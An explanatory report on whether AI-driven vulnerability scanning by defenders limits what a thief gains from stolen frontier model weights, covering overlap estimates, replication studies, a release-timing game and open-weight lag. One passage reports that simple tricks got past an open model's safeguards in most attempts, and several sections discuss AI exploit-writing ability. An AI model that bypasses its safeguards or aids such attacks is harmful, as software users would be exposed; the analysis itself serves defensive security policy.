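Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws that the two parties found, m is the number that both found, and N is the estimated total. The two firms from earlier found 200 and 150 flaws, with 30 in common, so the first firm found 20% of the flaws that the second firm found. If the second firm's 150 are a fair sample of all the flaws, the first firm's 200 are also about 20% of the total, which is therefore about 1,000.

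Suppose the first firm is the defender and the second is a thief. The defender has found 20% of the thief's flaws, so *r* is 0.2 and the thief has 120 flaws that the defender doesn't know about. About 680 more remain that neither has found. The estimated total is quite sensitive to *m*. With 20 shared flaws instead of 30 it would be 1,500, and with 40 it would be 750.

Easy flaws make the formula underestimate the total, because both searchers tend to find them and m becomes too large. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, of which 100 are easy and 900 are hard. Each searcher has an 80% chance of finding any easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding any hard one. On average each finds 125 flaws, 80 easy and 45 hard, and they share about 66, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 240. Since the two have found 184 between them, they would conclude that about 50 remain, when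 816 actually do.

The observed overlap in this example, 53%, is a correct value of *r* for the thief's whole list, but it is much too high for the hard flaws. These matter most because they are what the thief has left once the defender has fixed the easy ones. The defender has found only about two of the thief's 45 hard flaws, so *r* for these is only 0.05. A high rate of duplicates can therefore occur because few flaws are left to find or because both searchers have found mostly the easy ones, and the formula doesn't distinguish between these cases.

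The estimate can also be too high. If a thief deliberately searches code that defenders ignore, the number of flaws found by both (m) falls towards zero and the estimated total becomes extremely large, even though the program may contain few flaws. All these examples assume that the two searches are independent, except that some flaws are harder to find than others. Two copies of the same model are likely to find and miss the same flaws, so figures for duplicates among AI-found bugs need the same care.

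### Does software run out of flaws?

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined whether flaws were found less often over time in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. Ozment and Schechter chose it partly because, if even this project showed no improvement, others presumably wouldn't either. They traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years to the releases that introduced them, and found that 87 were already present in the version with which the study began.

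Reports of those old flaws became rarer, with developers fixing 51 in roughly the first three years and 21 in the last three. The decline was slow, however, and the flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Old code also stayed important, since 61% of the lines in the final version had not changed since the start. The rate of flaws in newer code varied widely between releases. The lines that developers added or changed for one release had 33 known flaws per million, while those for another had none reported by the end of the study.

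In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox flaws from 2011 to 2020. They found that the number of remaining flaws was falling in both projects, but today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

The number of reports can also fall because people have stopped looking. Ozment and Schechter had no measure of search effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software and found that the number of people committing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. Such data make it hard to tell whether fewer flaws remain or fewer people are working on them.

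Firefox's later history is a better guide. By Shi and his co-authors' measure, it had been getting safer for nine years, yet Mozilla's scan with Mythos Preview still found hundreds of flaws. Some of these may have been in newer code, but it seems likely that people had been running out of flaws they were able to find, and that Mythos Preview, a better searcher, could find many more.

Work on the Linux kernel shows how quickly that can happen again. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) describes how Yan Shoshitaishvili and his undergraduate students at Arizona State University used 479 kernel flaws that Mythos had reportedly found as their benchmark. With older GPT models, they found about 300 flaws. They found around 600 after giving the models a workflow like the one used with Mythos, and about 1,000 after training the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities. By then the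 students were finding flaws faster than they could write them up.

Estimating the kernel's total number of flaws from these figures requires knowing how many of the 479 were also among the 1,000. If all of them were, capture-recapture gives a total of about 1,000; if half were, about 2,000. Either number could be far too low, for the reason above. The result doesn't refute the LessWrong author's guess of 70 to 80%, which was about severe flaws only, while the students counted all kinds. But it suggests waiting for a second, differently built searcher before believing any such percentage.

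Tony Anscombe, who wrote the WeLiveSecurity article, hopes that the discovery of flaws will peak and then decline. AI could search all existing software, and developers could scan new code before releasing it. After that, only better models would find more flaws. He admits that this optimism may be misplaced.

Whether flaws run out also depends on whether somebody removes them. Nobody fixes abandoned products, so every flaw found in them stays open to whoever knows of it. In maintained products, programmers sometimes remove flaws by accident when they rewrite code. One exploit-development team told Ablon and Bogart that it prefers its flaws to disappear this way after about 18 months, because its customers then need new ones.

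Defenders could make a stolen model useless for finding flaws by removing the flaws that particular model can find, even if other flaws remain. A newer model might do this quite thoroughly. But the thief can also improve the search with a better workflow and further training, as the Arizona students did.

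## Whether defenders' AI finds the flaws a stolen model would find

Thieves don't publish the flaws they find, so nobody can compare their lists with the defenders' lists. The best substitute is to measure how often defenders who search the same code separately find the same flaws.

### Duplicates in bug reports

People who find serious flaws in the Linux kernel can report them to a private mailing list. In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted, the kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau wrote that the list had gone from two or three reports a week two years earlier to five to ten a day by early 2026. Most of the recent reports were correct, and every day some bug was reported by two different people, which Tarreau had never seen on the list before.

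Greg Kroah-Hartman, another kernel maintainer, added in April that the duplicates came from different groups within the few days it takes to merge a fix (greg k-h, 2026). He was replying to someone who had seen independent groups report the same flaw during an embargo, when those who know of a reported flaw keep it secret. In May Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, blamed people running the same AI tools over the same code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. People who report flaws to a private list can't see what others have filed. That month Tarreau (2026) drafted a passage for the kernel's *Documentation* telling finders to treat AI-found bugs as public, because they surface "across multiple researchers, often on the same day".

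These first-hand accounts don't include a count. If "every day" means about one duplicate a day, then 10 to 20% of reports were duplicates, which is close to the share Herr and colleagues found in bug trackers before AI. So the share of duplicates may not have changed much. Rediscovery is clearly faster, though, since the secret exploits in the RAND study lasted almost seven years on average before anyone else published the flaw. Unusually many people also test new models on the kernel, so other software probably sees fewer duplicates.

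Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, provide one measured rate of duplicate findings. PentesterLab (2026) describes a bot that Joseph Thacker and a partner spent five months building. It reported 126 vulnerabilities, of which 35, or 28%, were duplicates. A duplicate rate is the right kind of fraction for estimating *r*, but a thief would avoid the crowded targets that bounty hunters share.

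Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws its models have found suggests a much lower figure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 1,654 duplicates (1,670 in its table) among 37,966 findings in November, or 4.4%. But the ledger doesn't support the conclusion that AI searchers rarely find the same flaws.

The ledger listed only two duplicates in early September. The overlap between searchers can't have grown several hundredfold in eight weeks, so most of the increase must come from when somebody checked the findings and updated the records. Most findings were also still unpublished, and an outsider may have found any of those without Anthropic knowing. VulnCheck attributes the duplicates to findings sitting in a queue while other people find and fix the same flaws. If that's right, the count will keep rising.

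The bigger problem is that the ledger's duplicates are flaws that Anthropic and another defender both found. If a thief ran the same model over the same code, Anthropic would be the defender most likely to have the thief's flaws on its list, but the ledger doesn't measure the overlap between Anthropic's findings and the thief's. It also doesn't record flaws that attackers found and kept secret.

### Replaying Mythos Preview's finds

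Several security companies and researchers have tried to use other models to find the published flaws that Mythos Preview found. If ordinary models can find them, defenders who lack the best model could still remove many of the flaws that a thief with the best model would find.

Most of them tried the same two flaws. In FreeBSD, an operating system used in servers and storage devices, the code makes the textbook mistake of copying a login credential into a fixed 128-byte space without checking that it fits. The other flaw, which had been in the code for 27 years, is in OpenBSD's handling of network traffic. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps in the data that the other side has received, and an invalid range can make it mishandle that list.

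Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on five cases, with three runs each. Vidoc gave each model the file that contained the flaw. The model planned how to split the file into chunks, and a separate agent then examined each chunk. The FreeBSD flaw was in chunk 30 of 42, which was 58 lines long. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in the cryptography library Botan in all three runs. Only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw, also in all three runs. Neither model fully identified the flaws in the video software FFmpeg or in wolfSSL.

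The wolfSSL case is CVE-2026-5194, the forged-certificate flaw. In Vidoc's closest run, the model found that the code never checks the length of a hash, a short digest used in verifying a signature. The real error is that the code accepts a kind of hash that doesn't suit the key. A maintainer who acted on the model's report might have added the length check and left the forgery possible.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Semgrep gave five models the whole file and asked them to find the vulnerability, eight times each for the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. No run fully identified either flaw. When Semgrep supplied only the faulty function, the models did much better but still rarely explained the whole flaw correctly. Semgrep argues that models find the flaw reliably only when the prompt describes how it works, and it criticizes an experiment by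 AISLE, another security company, on those grounds.

AISLE isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight models, some very small, with hints such as to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, and one fully recovered the OpenBSD flaw. Many people who cited the experiment claimed far more than AISLE did. In its later summary in *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), AISLE claimed only that small models recovered much of the published analysis once somebody had isolated the code.

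David and Gervais (2026) ran a more careful academic test in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They gave three models the file containing each of six flaws, with tools for reading code but no hints. The models identified the right flaw in 6 of 54 attempts, and GPT-5.5 accounted for five of those. The paper credits the sixth to Claude Opus 4.7, but the model identifier it lists belongs to Claude Opus 4, which was about a year old at the time, so the comparison is not a fair test of Anthropic's newer models.

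| Experiment | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | Relevant code, with hints | All 8 models | 1 of 8 models |
| Semgrep | The faulty function | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mostly right in 8 of 8 runs each | Opus 4.6 fully right in 1 of 8 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
| Vidoc | The file, in chunks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in 3 of 3 runs each | Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
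| David and Gervais | The file, with code-reading tools | GPT-5.5 in 3 of 3 runs | No model in any run |
| Semgrep | The whole file | GPT-5.4 partly right in 2 of 8 runs, no model fully | No model fully, Opus 4.6 missed it in all 8 runs |

Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in every run at Vidoc and missed it in every whole-file run at Semgrep, though the weights, file and flaw were the same. Semgrep graded more strictly, but Opus 4.6 named the wrong function in all of those runs, so grading doesn't explain the difference. The difference probably comes from how Vidoc divided up the work. A defender and a thief with identical weights could get different results for the same reason.

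### Why recognising a flaw is easier than finding one

Someone who gives a model the right file has already done most of the search. A model working alone has to choose among thousands of files, find the right lines, suspect the right flaw and discard false findings. Thacker's bot had to discard about 80% of its raw findings because they were false.

PentesterLab describes a test by Eddie Zhang that separates searching for a flaw from recognizing it. Zhang knew of an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses, so no model could have read about it. An autonomous agent searched for almost 12 hours, used 60 million tokens and missed it. A much simpler harness had a model on a local machine review the program file by file. It used 120 million tokens and found the flaw every time. Almost every model Zhang tried spotted the flaw once the review reached the right file.

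Even when given the right file, a model can pursue the wrong flaw. In David and Gervais's transcripts, the most common failure was that the model settled early on another plausible flaw and never reached the target. In one run, GPT-5.5 was looking for one FFmpeg flaw and found a different one in the same file that Mythos Preview had also found. That run counts as a failure in the experiment, but the finding would have been useful to a defender.

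So the replications don't show that defenders with ordinary models would have found Mythos Preview's flaws unprompted. They suggest that running a weaker model repeatedly can partly make up for not having a better one, at least where the flaw is visible in one file. Simecek and colleagues tested ten small models on 95 flaws that AISLE's system had discovered, again with the target files supplied. The best model found 65 in four passes, and all ten together found 85. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but 31% of those in C, the language of most operating systems and encryption libraries.

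### How far two searches agree

Three studies from 2026 measured what the duplicates only hint at, by running models repeatedly over the same code and comparing the lists.

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of model and software tools, twice each, over about 150 files of a program in commercial use. Its flaws weren't public at the time. After review they counted 265 distinct security flaws. For each combination they compared the two runs by the Jaccard index, which is the number of flaws on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. If two lists are equally long and have an index of J, each shares this fraction of its flaws with the other:

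2J / (1 + J)

The range therefore corresponds to an overlap rate of about 52 to 91%. If a defender and a thief each scanned this program once with the same model and the same tools, *r* could be no higher than the overlap rate, and it would be lower if the thief sometimes found a flaw before the defender did.

Defenders can run more than one scan, though. The best combination found only 160 of the 265 flaws in its two runs, but just 38 flaws were unique to one model, an average of fewer than two per combination. If defenders had used all but one of these models and a thief had used the remaining one, the thief would have found almost no flaws that the defenders had missed. This is probably close to the best case for defenders, because the program is small and 24 models searched all the same files.

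The results for the Windows kernel are much worse for defenders. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the compiled form of 12 Windows components, with no source code and no hint of where to look. They then tested the reported crashes on a version of Windows nine months newer. The models had found 70 distinct flaws that were still open, and only 16 of these had been found by more than one model. GPT-6 Sol, the strongest of the seven, found 46. The other six models together therefore found at most 16 of those 46, or 35%.

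Kim and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Sol over the same components 11 times, varying the analysis tools. The runs produced 324 finds of still-open flaws, covering 125 distinct flaws, so each flaw turned up in fewer than three runs on average. At least 58 flaws appeared in only one run each. Those make up 18% of the 324 finds, so for a typical run, nearly a fifth of the flaws it found were missed by all ten other runs of the same weights. A defender who has scanned a large program once with the same model a thief has stolen should expect the thief to find many flaws that the scan missed.

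These Windows figures leave out every flaw that Microsoft fixed during the nine months, and those are probably the ones that several searchers tend to find. The record of fixes is more encouraging. Of 64 finds serious enough to let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges, Microsoft had repaired the reported defect itself in 48, or 75%. That share is the closest thing to a measurement of *r* × *s*, the chance that defenders both found and fixed a flaw the model can find. It is probably somewhat too high, because a flaw that several models found counts several times, and the model might have seen the fix in training for up to 11% of all finds. It also reflects only the end of the nine months, and a thief could have used the flaws during that time.

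Over those nine months Microsoft fixed 228 flaws in the 12 components, and the seven models had found only 58 of them, so the encouraging figure doesn't mean that the models and Microsoft were finding the same set of flaws. The models found only some of a large number of flaws, and most of the serious ones they found happened to be ones that Microsoft also found.

The flaws that searchers agree on are mostly familiar ones. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had Claude models scan ten small web applications five times each. Of the models' 158 finds that Snyk's rule-based scanner also reports, 134 recurred in all five runs, whereas 80 of their 161 other reports appeared only once. Some of the one-off reports must be false alarms, so this isn't a clean measure of hard flaws, but the pattern resembles the earlier example with easy and hard flaws.

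Models also tend to miss the same flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight AI agents on code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities. The best four each found about three in four, but all eight missed the same 23, far more than if their errors were independent. These shared misses don't weaken the argument that defenders' AI lowers the value of stolen weights, because a flaw that the stolen model can't find is of no use to the thief, whether or not defenders know about it.

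### What a thief would do differently

The repeated runs measure the chance variation that comes from randomness in how a model picks each word. A real thief would also deliberately do things differently from defenders.

Instructions are the easiest thing to change. Galea Curmi and Wilde compared a bare prompt with a detailed one that included a map of how the program's functions call each other. The detailed prompt nearly doubled the number of flaws that a small model found, while GPT-5.5 found 80 with either prompt. They note that this kind of context can change which flaws a model finds even when the total stays the same. With the map, models reported fewer passwords left in log files and more ways to trick the server into making requests for an attacker. A different list of flaws is useful to a thief who wants ones that defenders lack, even if the list is the same length.

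Computing power seems to matter more. Simecek and colleagues found that one pass recovered on average 68% of the flaws the same model found in four. In the Windows tests, GPT-6 Sol found 51 flaws in its first million tokens of output per component, 22 in the second and 43 in the third, with no sign of running out. Grok 4.7, from the company xAI, found 18, then 6, then 1. Longer searches evidently keep turning up flaws with a strong model but not with a weaker one, and thieves will presumably steal the weights of strong models. A state that searches one target for weeks could find many flaws that a defender missed in a day's scan. On the most popular software, however, defenders as a group may well use more computing power than any thief.

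Defenders therefore can't treat code as safe just because a model has read it. For 77 of the 110 still-open finds in the seven-model comparison, another model had already examined the faulty function by the same point in its own search and never reported a flaw there. All six other models examined the function containing one of these flaws early in their searches, but only GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, reported the flaw, much later in its search.

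The maker of a closed product has an advantage in finding its flaws because it has the source code and the labels that name functions and data, which a thief usually lacks. When Kim and colleagues removed the labels, GPT-6 Sol found 37% fewer flaws, and when they removed the main tool for making compiled code readable, it found 67% fewer. A thief who also steals the source code does not have this disadvantage.

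The choice of target matters more than any of this, but none of the studies measures it because each gave every searcher the same code. The field reports are limited in the same way because they cover the Linux kernel and bounty programmes, where many people already look for flaws. Programs that no defender has scanned, for which *r* is close to zero, aren't hard to find. PentesterLab recounts that, after the phpIPAM test, the same file-by-file harness went through myVesta, a control panel for web servers, and found a previously unknown flaw within eight hours.

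On neglected code with fairly plain flaws, a thief gains little from stolen weights, because a free model run locally finds much the same flaws. The stolen model's extra ability matters most on hard targets such as operating systems and encryption libraries, many of which are also the programs that defenders scan most. The thief's best prospects are probably targets that are both hard and neglected, such as the software inside industrial controllers and network equipment. Nobody has published a rate of overlap between the flaws that different models find in such software.

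## How long defenders stay ahead of a thief

To stop a thief from using a flaw, defenders have to find and fix it first. They need a head start, a period in which they have a capability that attackers lack. With Claude Mythos Preview, the head start began before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. Mosk notes that many launch partners had by then been using it for several weeks. A head start ends when attackers get a model that is about as good, either by stealing weights or by waiting until someone publishes them.

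### When the theft happens

The defensive argument is weakest if a thief steals the model before any defender has it. Leading laboratories hold stronger models than they have released, so there is usually such a model to steal. The gap between released and unreleased models can be large. Claude Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's best public model when it came out on 28 May, seven weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in building exploits for 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. A thief who copied Mythos Preview before the partners received it would have been looking for flaws in software that defenders could check only with weaker tools.

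*r* is then close to zero for the flaws that only the stolen model can find. The developer is a partial exception, since it can use its model to scan open-source code before others have access. But it can't read most companies' private source code, and it doesn't write or install their fixes.

A theft during restricted release hurts defenders without access to the model much more than those with it. Firms with access keep the benefit of every fix they have already shipped, and after the theft they search with the same model as the thief. In April, the twelve launch partners and about 40 other organisations had access, and roughly 150 more had it from 2 June. All other defenders have to rely on weaker tools.

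Once a model is in general release, defenders have had months to scan for flaws. A thief then mostly gains the ability to use the model without the developer's filters and logs, which can still be valuable. The public version is restricted for defenders too, so a small software company without vetted access may have a less capable tool than the thief.

### A model of the release decision

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the head start as something a laboratory chooses. In its game, a laboratory with a new model commits to a policy, and then a defender and an attacker each respond as well as they can. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game.

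The laboratory can release the model to both sides at once, withhold it from both, or choose a pre-release, in which the defender gets the model immediately and the attacker gets it some number of weeks later. The paper's term for withholding the model from both sides is an "embargo", which is unrelated to the embargo on a reported flaw.

The defender and attacker then race to patch or exploit one to three flaws over 48 weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. The patch spreads steadily and reaches every system nine weeks after it ships. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week, doing damage in proportion to the share of systems still unpatched. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also reverse-engineer it to create an exploit.

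Each side attempts one step on one flaw per week, and its model determines the chance of success. Mythos Preview has a 31% chance of finding the flaw in a given week and a 26% chance of turning a known flaw into an exploit. For Claude Opus 4.6, the chances are 22% and 14%. A step with a weekly chance *p* takes 1/*p* weeks on average, so adding up 1/*p* over the steps gives the average time each side needs for a single flaw:

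| Who has Mythos Preview (the other side has Opus 4.6) | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a fix | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |
| Attacker only | 7.1 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 6.1 weeks |

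The table leaves out the route through the published patch, but it captures most of the paper's reasoning. The defender has more steps to complete, so giving both sides a better model saves the attacker 4.6 weeks and the defender only 3.0. In the full game that Landolt and colleagues solve, the defender gains much only by having a better model than the attacker. Moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender hardly better off.

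For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the laboratory's best choice in the two-flaw game is a pre-release of 24 weeks, or about 168 days. Compared with public release, this cuts the frequency of attacks by about a fifth and saves the defender 3.48 units of damage. (One unit is a week's use of a working exploit against systems that all lack the fix.)

Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 168 days is uncertain. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 84 days. It also depends on what each week of delay costs the laboratory, for which there are no public data. The success rates are estimates that five copies of GPT-5.1, each assigned the role of a different security expert, made from benchmark results. The preference for some pre-release is less sensitive to these estimates. It was the best policy in 80 to 95% of cases when the researchers varied the rates within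 the panel's range of disagreement.

Other assumptions matter more for theft. One is that there is a single defender, who gets the model immediately and can see how far the attacker has progressed. The others are that there are no rival laboratories and that the laboratory can keep the model from the attacker for exactly as long as it likes.

Landolt and colleagues don't consider what happens if that last assumption fails, so the following is an inference from their model. A theft in week 5 of a 24-week window leaves the defender with a 5-week window. A theft on the first day is equivalent to public release and eliminates the whole gain of 3.48. The laboratory still loses 1.2 units from the 24-week delay, at the paper's rate of 0.05 a week, so by its own accounting it would have done better to release the model to everyone. A theft in week 20 does much less harm, because by then the defender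 has usually shipped a fix and most systems have it.

The game uses one attacker to represent all attackers, but a real thief may keep the weights private, leaving other attackers a generation behind. The overall damage would then be smaller than in the game, though not for the thief's own targets. The damage could be greater if nobody notices the theft, because the defender would go on testing patches at a comfortable pace, believing that weeks of the window remained.

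The last row of the table shows a theft that happens before defenders have the model. None of the laboratory's three policies produces this situation. It is the worst of the four for defenders, with the attacker ahead by six weeks, about twice as long as under public release.

### How fast rivals catch up

Defenders' head start also shrinks without any theft, as other companies catch up. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, Anthropic estimated at the announcement that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a comparable model. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company, in 2 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview completed it in 3, a difference that could easily be chance. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the UK AI Security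 Institute's expert-level tasks, with 71.4% to Mythos Preview's 68.6%.

GPT-5.5 was further behind at writing exploits. It scored 40.7 on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview, and in an academic test on 898 real vulnerabilities it produced working exploits for 120, compared with Mythos Preview's 157. The newer version of Mythos Preview also pulled ahead on The Last Ones, finishing 6 of 10 runs to GPT-5.5's 3. But by late June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, so Anthropic's lead over its closest rival had lasted less than three months.

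A rival's closed model gives defenders a second tool and doesn't help a thief as long as its weights stay secret. But it also adds a second set of weights worth stealing. A breach at either company can end the defenders' head start, so their lead is only as secure as the less well-guarded company.

An attacker can get open-weight models simply by waiting for their release. To measure how far these models lag behind closed ones, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds the closed model that performed about as well and counts the months between the two releases. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on tasks that test single skills. On simulated networks,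 it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than single-skill tasks.

The lag in months doesn't account for price. On tasks that both models solved reliably, DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker could make more than 40 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which may make up for some of the difference in ability.

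AISI also warned that its estimate didn't predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. ExploitBench gives a better idea of that, because it tests the skill at which Mythos Preview stood out:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Weights | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Closed | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Closed | 40.7 |
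| GLM-5.2 | June | Open | 21.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July | Open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Open | 54.4 |

Mosk cites the first three scores, of which the GLM-5.2 figure comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 a slightly higher 24. It also shows that a model can get a middling score without ever reaching the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 did not reach that stage for any of the 41 flaws, while the best models reached it for 20 on average. However, Kimi K3 did complete The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview did.

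GLM-5.3 then closed most of the remaining gap in a single step. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), citing Z.ai's announcement, reports a score of 54.4, which is more than double its predecessor's from two months earlier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, which Anthropic had not done with Mythos Preview. A trailing lab that concentrates on hacking can therefore catch up faster in that area than its general progress would suggest.

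Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights to give selected security partners a head start, but for only two weeks. Anthropic's researchers tested the model in September and reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that it was strong at building complete exploits on its own and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts. They concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived.

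GLM-5.3 does less well at long attacks. Irregular found that the model could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

The newest overall estimate comes from Epoch AI, which combines several hacking tests into one index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated the figure in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. Six to seven months before that date is late March or April, about when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

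A difference of a month or two between such estimates is too small to mean much. Even for general ability, where more data exist, Epoch AI calculated that the lag has averaged four months since January, while CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

The closed models have also improved. By July the leading US models averaged 76.2 on ExploitBench (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), and the Astra models later succeeded on the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network. If the lag of 6 to 7 months holds, attackers will have a model like GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027 without stealing one.

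### What the theft saves

On this view, a thief gains the months between the theft and the day an equally good model becomes free to download. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, to the end of August. For exploit writing, a thief who took Mythos Preview on the day it was announced would have gained a little under five months. A theft on 2 June would have given the thief a little under three months, and one in October very little. For long intrusions, where GLM-5.3 is weaker, the gain would have lasted longer.

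AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, defenders with a lead of 6 to 7 months have models that can complete hacking tasks about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as the thief's model can. Recent models have beaten that trend.

Whether a few months are enough depends on how well the target is maintained, and theft helps an attacker most against well-maintained targets. Landolt and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison. A defender who starts using Mythos Preview on the day it is announced ships a fix for a given flaw after about 10 weeks and has it on every system after 19. GLM-5.3's weights became available after about 20 weeks. An attacker who waited for them would find the flaw fixed on every system, whereas a thief would have had a working exploit in week 7, three weeks before the fix shipped.

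If a target rarely installs updates, an attacker who waits for a comparable free model can do nearly as well as one who steals the weights. The flaw will still be open when the free model is released, so the theft only lets the attacker break in sooner. That matters a great deal to a government that expects a war this year, or to a criminal who wants to get in before competitors do. It matters less to a spy agency with no deadline, although getting in earlier lets the agency collect more.

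Even a short lead over freely available models is useful to a thief, because attackers can use newly published fixes to find and exploit flaws before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that users had not yet received into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each gap between publishing a fix and delivering it to users closes within weeks, but the next set of fixes opens another. A thief with a five-month lead would have had several such gaps in which no freely available model was as capable as the stolen one.

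Defenders also spend part of their head start learning to use the model. Companies that tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 got the best results when experienced researchers checked the findings, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, initially found that about 30% of the reported flaws in its products were false alarms. Its product chief, Lee Klarich, expects attackers to have less to learn because they already know how to exploit software.

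Uren's argument based on open-weight progress applies best to a single theft. A state with lasting access to a laboratory's systems could copy each new model when training finished. It would then have each new model before defenders did, and would stay half a year or more ahead of open-weight models.

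## What the defensive scanning programs have found

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the first large public test of AI systems that find and fix software flaws, a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge that ended in August 2025. Teams built systems that searched open-source programs and wrote patches without human help. DARPA had planted flaws in the code, so unlike with ordinary software, it knew how many there were to find. By its count, the seven finalists' systems together found 54 planted flaws, more than three quarters of the total, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the code.

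Google was already searching ordinary software with Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and the company's Project Zero security team. In 2024, Big Sleep found a flaw in an unreleased version of SQLite, a database engine in most phones and browsers, and the developers fixed it before release. A second SQLite flaw (CVE-2025-6965) is more relevant to stolen weights. In July 2025, Google said its analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw, and that Big Sleep had then found it before they could use it.

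This was a rare public example of pre-emption, the removal of a flaw that attackers would otherwise have used. But Google had a tip about where to look, and someone searching privately with a stolen model might give analysts no such clue before attacking. In August 2025, Google announced Big Sleep's first batch of 20 flaws, mostly in open-source software. The agent found and reproduced each flaw, and a human expert checked each report before it went out.

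### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, covers two searches. In one, partner organisations run Claude Mythos Preview on their own code, check the results and tell Anthropic how many flaws they found. In the other, Anthropic scans open-source projects with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. It sends the raw results, called candidates, to six outside security firms, which check them and report the real flaws to the maintainers. Some maintainers ask for everything at once, so Anthropic sends them candidates that no outside firm has checked.

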